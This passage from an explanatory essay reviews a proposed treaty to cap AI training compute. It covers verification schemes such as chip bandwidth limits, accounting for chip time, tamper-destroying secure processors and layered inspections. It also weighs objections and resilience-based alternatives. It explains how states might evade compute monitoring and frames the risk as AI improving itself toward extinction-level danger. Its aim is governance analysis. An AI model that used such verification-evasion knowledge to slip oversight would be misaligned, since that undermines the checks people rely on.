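The United States already regulates some remote use of its chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that since 19 November it has required a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. That amount equals roughly 760 H100s, nearly 50 times the treaty's limit. The rule serves American policy towards China and doesn't restrict what American companies train, but it shows that a government can write a limit on computing power into ordinary trade law.

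### Checking what the chips do

A location check can't reveal whether a chip is answering customers' questions or training a new model. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on data connections particularly promising. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while text answers take up very little. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but give the group only a slow connection to everything else. The group could still serve customers, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Such a limit would need only small changes to existing technology, plus regular access to the building.

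Another method is to account for all the chips' time. The operator declares every job, inspectors rerun a sample of them on computers that both sides trust, and the operator shows that too little time remains for a forbidden run. The treaty's low limit makes this very demanding. Ten thousand H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, or 0.3% of a year, so the operator would have to account for roughly 99.7% of the chips' time. For 100,000 chips, the share would be more than 99.9%.

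The monitoring equipment must also withstand a government's attempts to defeat it. One design attaches a secure processor to each AI chip and encloses both in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. Until such devices are reliable, Scher and colleagues would rely on cameras and resident inspectors. If these were not enough, operators would have to switch the chips off while inspectors watched, which would also end legitimate use of the chips.

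*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends six layers of checking, so that a cheat who gets past one may still be caught by another. The three technical layers are security features inside chips, devices that monitor the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The three human layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Governments could set up the human layers fairly soon, but nobody knows how many cheats they would catch. The technical layers need considerably more research, without which determined states could probably get around them. All six are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so they offer little reassurance about clusters of 17 or 100 chips.

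Pausing the production of new AI chips would be easier to check. Barnett and colleagues point out that rivals could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that a factory had closed. But a pause wouldn't stop anyone from training a dangerous model on the chips that already exist, and it would deprive ordinary users of new ones.

### Objections to the treaty

Restricting research would intrude on people's lives more than inspecting buildings would. Scher and colleagues would have governments interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, monitor their employment and place foreign auditors in some organisations. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are essential, so most people would never meet an inspector. But the treaty, which has no end date, would also ban teaching and publishing prohibited research,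 and this would seriously limit academic freedom.

Baker and colleagues reply that superintelligence would threaten freedom more, because one to ten people might control it. This will persuade only people who already expect superintelligence fairly soon. Their better argument is that waiting would lead to more surveillance. If a dangerous model could run on 16 chips, governments would have to search far more places to stop people from running it than to prevent its training. They also propose safeguards, such as technology that keeps companies' data confidential and a rule that several parties must approve any enforcement action.

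The treaty would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI. Members could keep using existing models and developing specialised systems, such as those for drug discovery or climate modelling. They could not train a general-purpose model above the limit, however useful it might be, unless the technical body made an exception. Scher and colleagues accept this loss in order to avoid extinction, so the strength of their case depends on how likely one thinks extinction is.

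Rival states may refuse to take part. The authors admit that governments lack the political will today, and estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Barnett answers that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. The plan's first stage is also undemanding. It includes a joint declaration on responsible AI and limited disclosure of hardware data, which the AI dialogue that the US announced in September could take up.

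A weakness of the draft is that a surprise inspection needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which at first means the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection on its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its spies. If a country kept violating the treaty, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression. The threat might be credible against a small state, but it is hard to imagine a nuclear power keeping that promise after a strike on its own soil.

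The most basic objection, which Barnett concedes, is that nobody agrees where the danger begins. No test can establish how many untracked chips are too many, or whether a model could start a runaway process of AI research, and governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. Barnett concludes that they should act early, since they can lift an unnecessary restriction but can't recall a released model. However, a long halt would also do irreversible harm to anyone who died of a disease that better AI would have helped to cure.

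Barnett's reasoning therefore supports cheap preparations much more strongly than an immediate halt. Governments could register large stocks of chips, require secure location checks in new ones, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They could also fund research on monitoring, keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to cooperate, and make developers report dangerous abilities and incidents. None of these measures would stop a company from training its next model. The chip register would also help police looking for a stolen model by showing which machines could run it.

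### Reforming institutions and building resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would put more emphasis on reforming institutions and making society resilient enough to withstand harm and recover from it than on slowing AI down. They consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that the speed at which people and organisations change will matter more than the speed at which models improve. They criticise both AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest opponents for assuming that superintelligence would overcome every other obstacle, which makes slowing AI down look like the main way to stay safe.

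In their example from medicine, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years, so they ask how regulators could make testing quicker and more efficient. The same approach suits many of the failures in stopping AI systems. Clear rules about who must stop a test might have corrected OpenAI's decision in June to let one continue after an alarm, but a limit on training would not have.

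Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a plan that depends on keeping dangerous weights from spreading will eventually fail, and society will need secure software, backup power and good fraud detection whether or not it limits training. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

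Scher and colleagues consider resilience worthwhile but insufficient. Some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, may be cheap and extremely hard to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, there may be a dangerous period before they have secured every hospital and power company. This reply is strong for harm that kills many people at once or that nobody can reverse, but Kapoor and colleagues have the stronger argument on fraud and most cyberattacks.

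Much of the remaining disagreement is about how soon AI could improve itself without people. Kapoor and colleagues plan to measure this by regularly giving AI agents long, open-ended research projects. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers, though a better model could change that quickly. If the agents begin to succeed, governments may want to limit training at short notice, which they can do only if they already know where the chips are.
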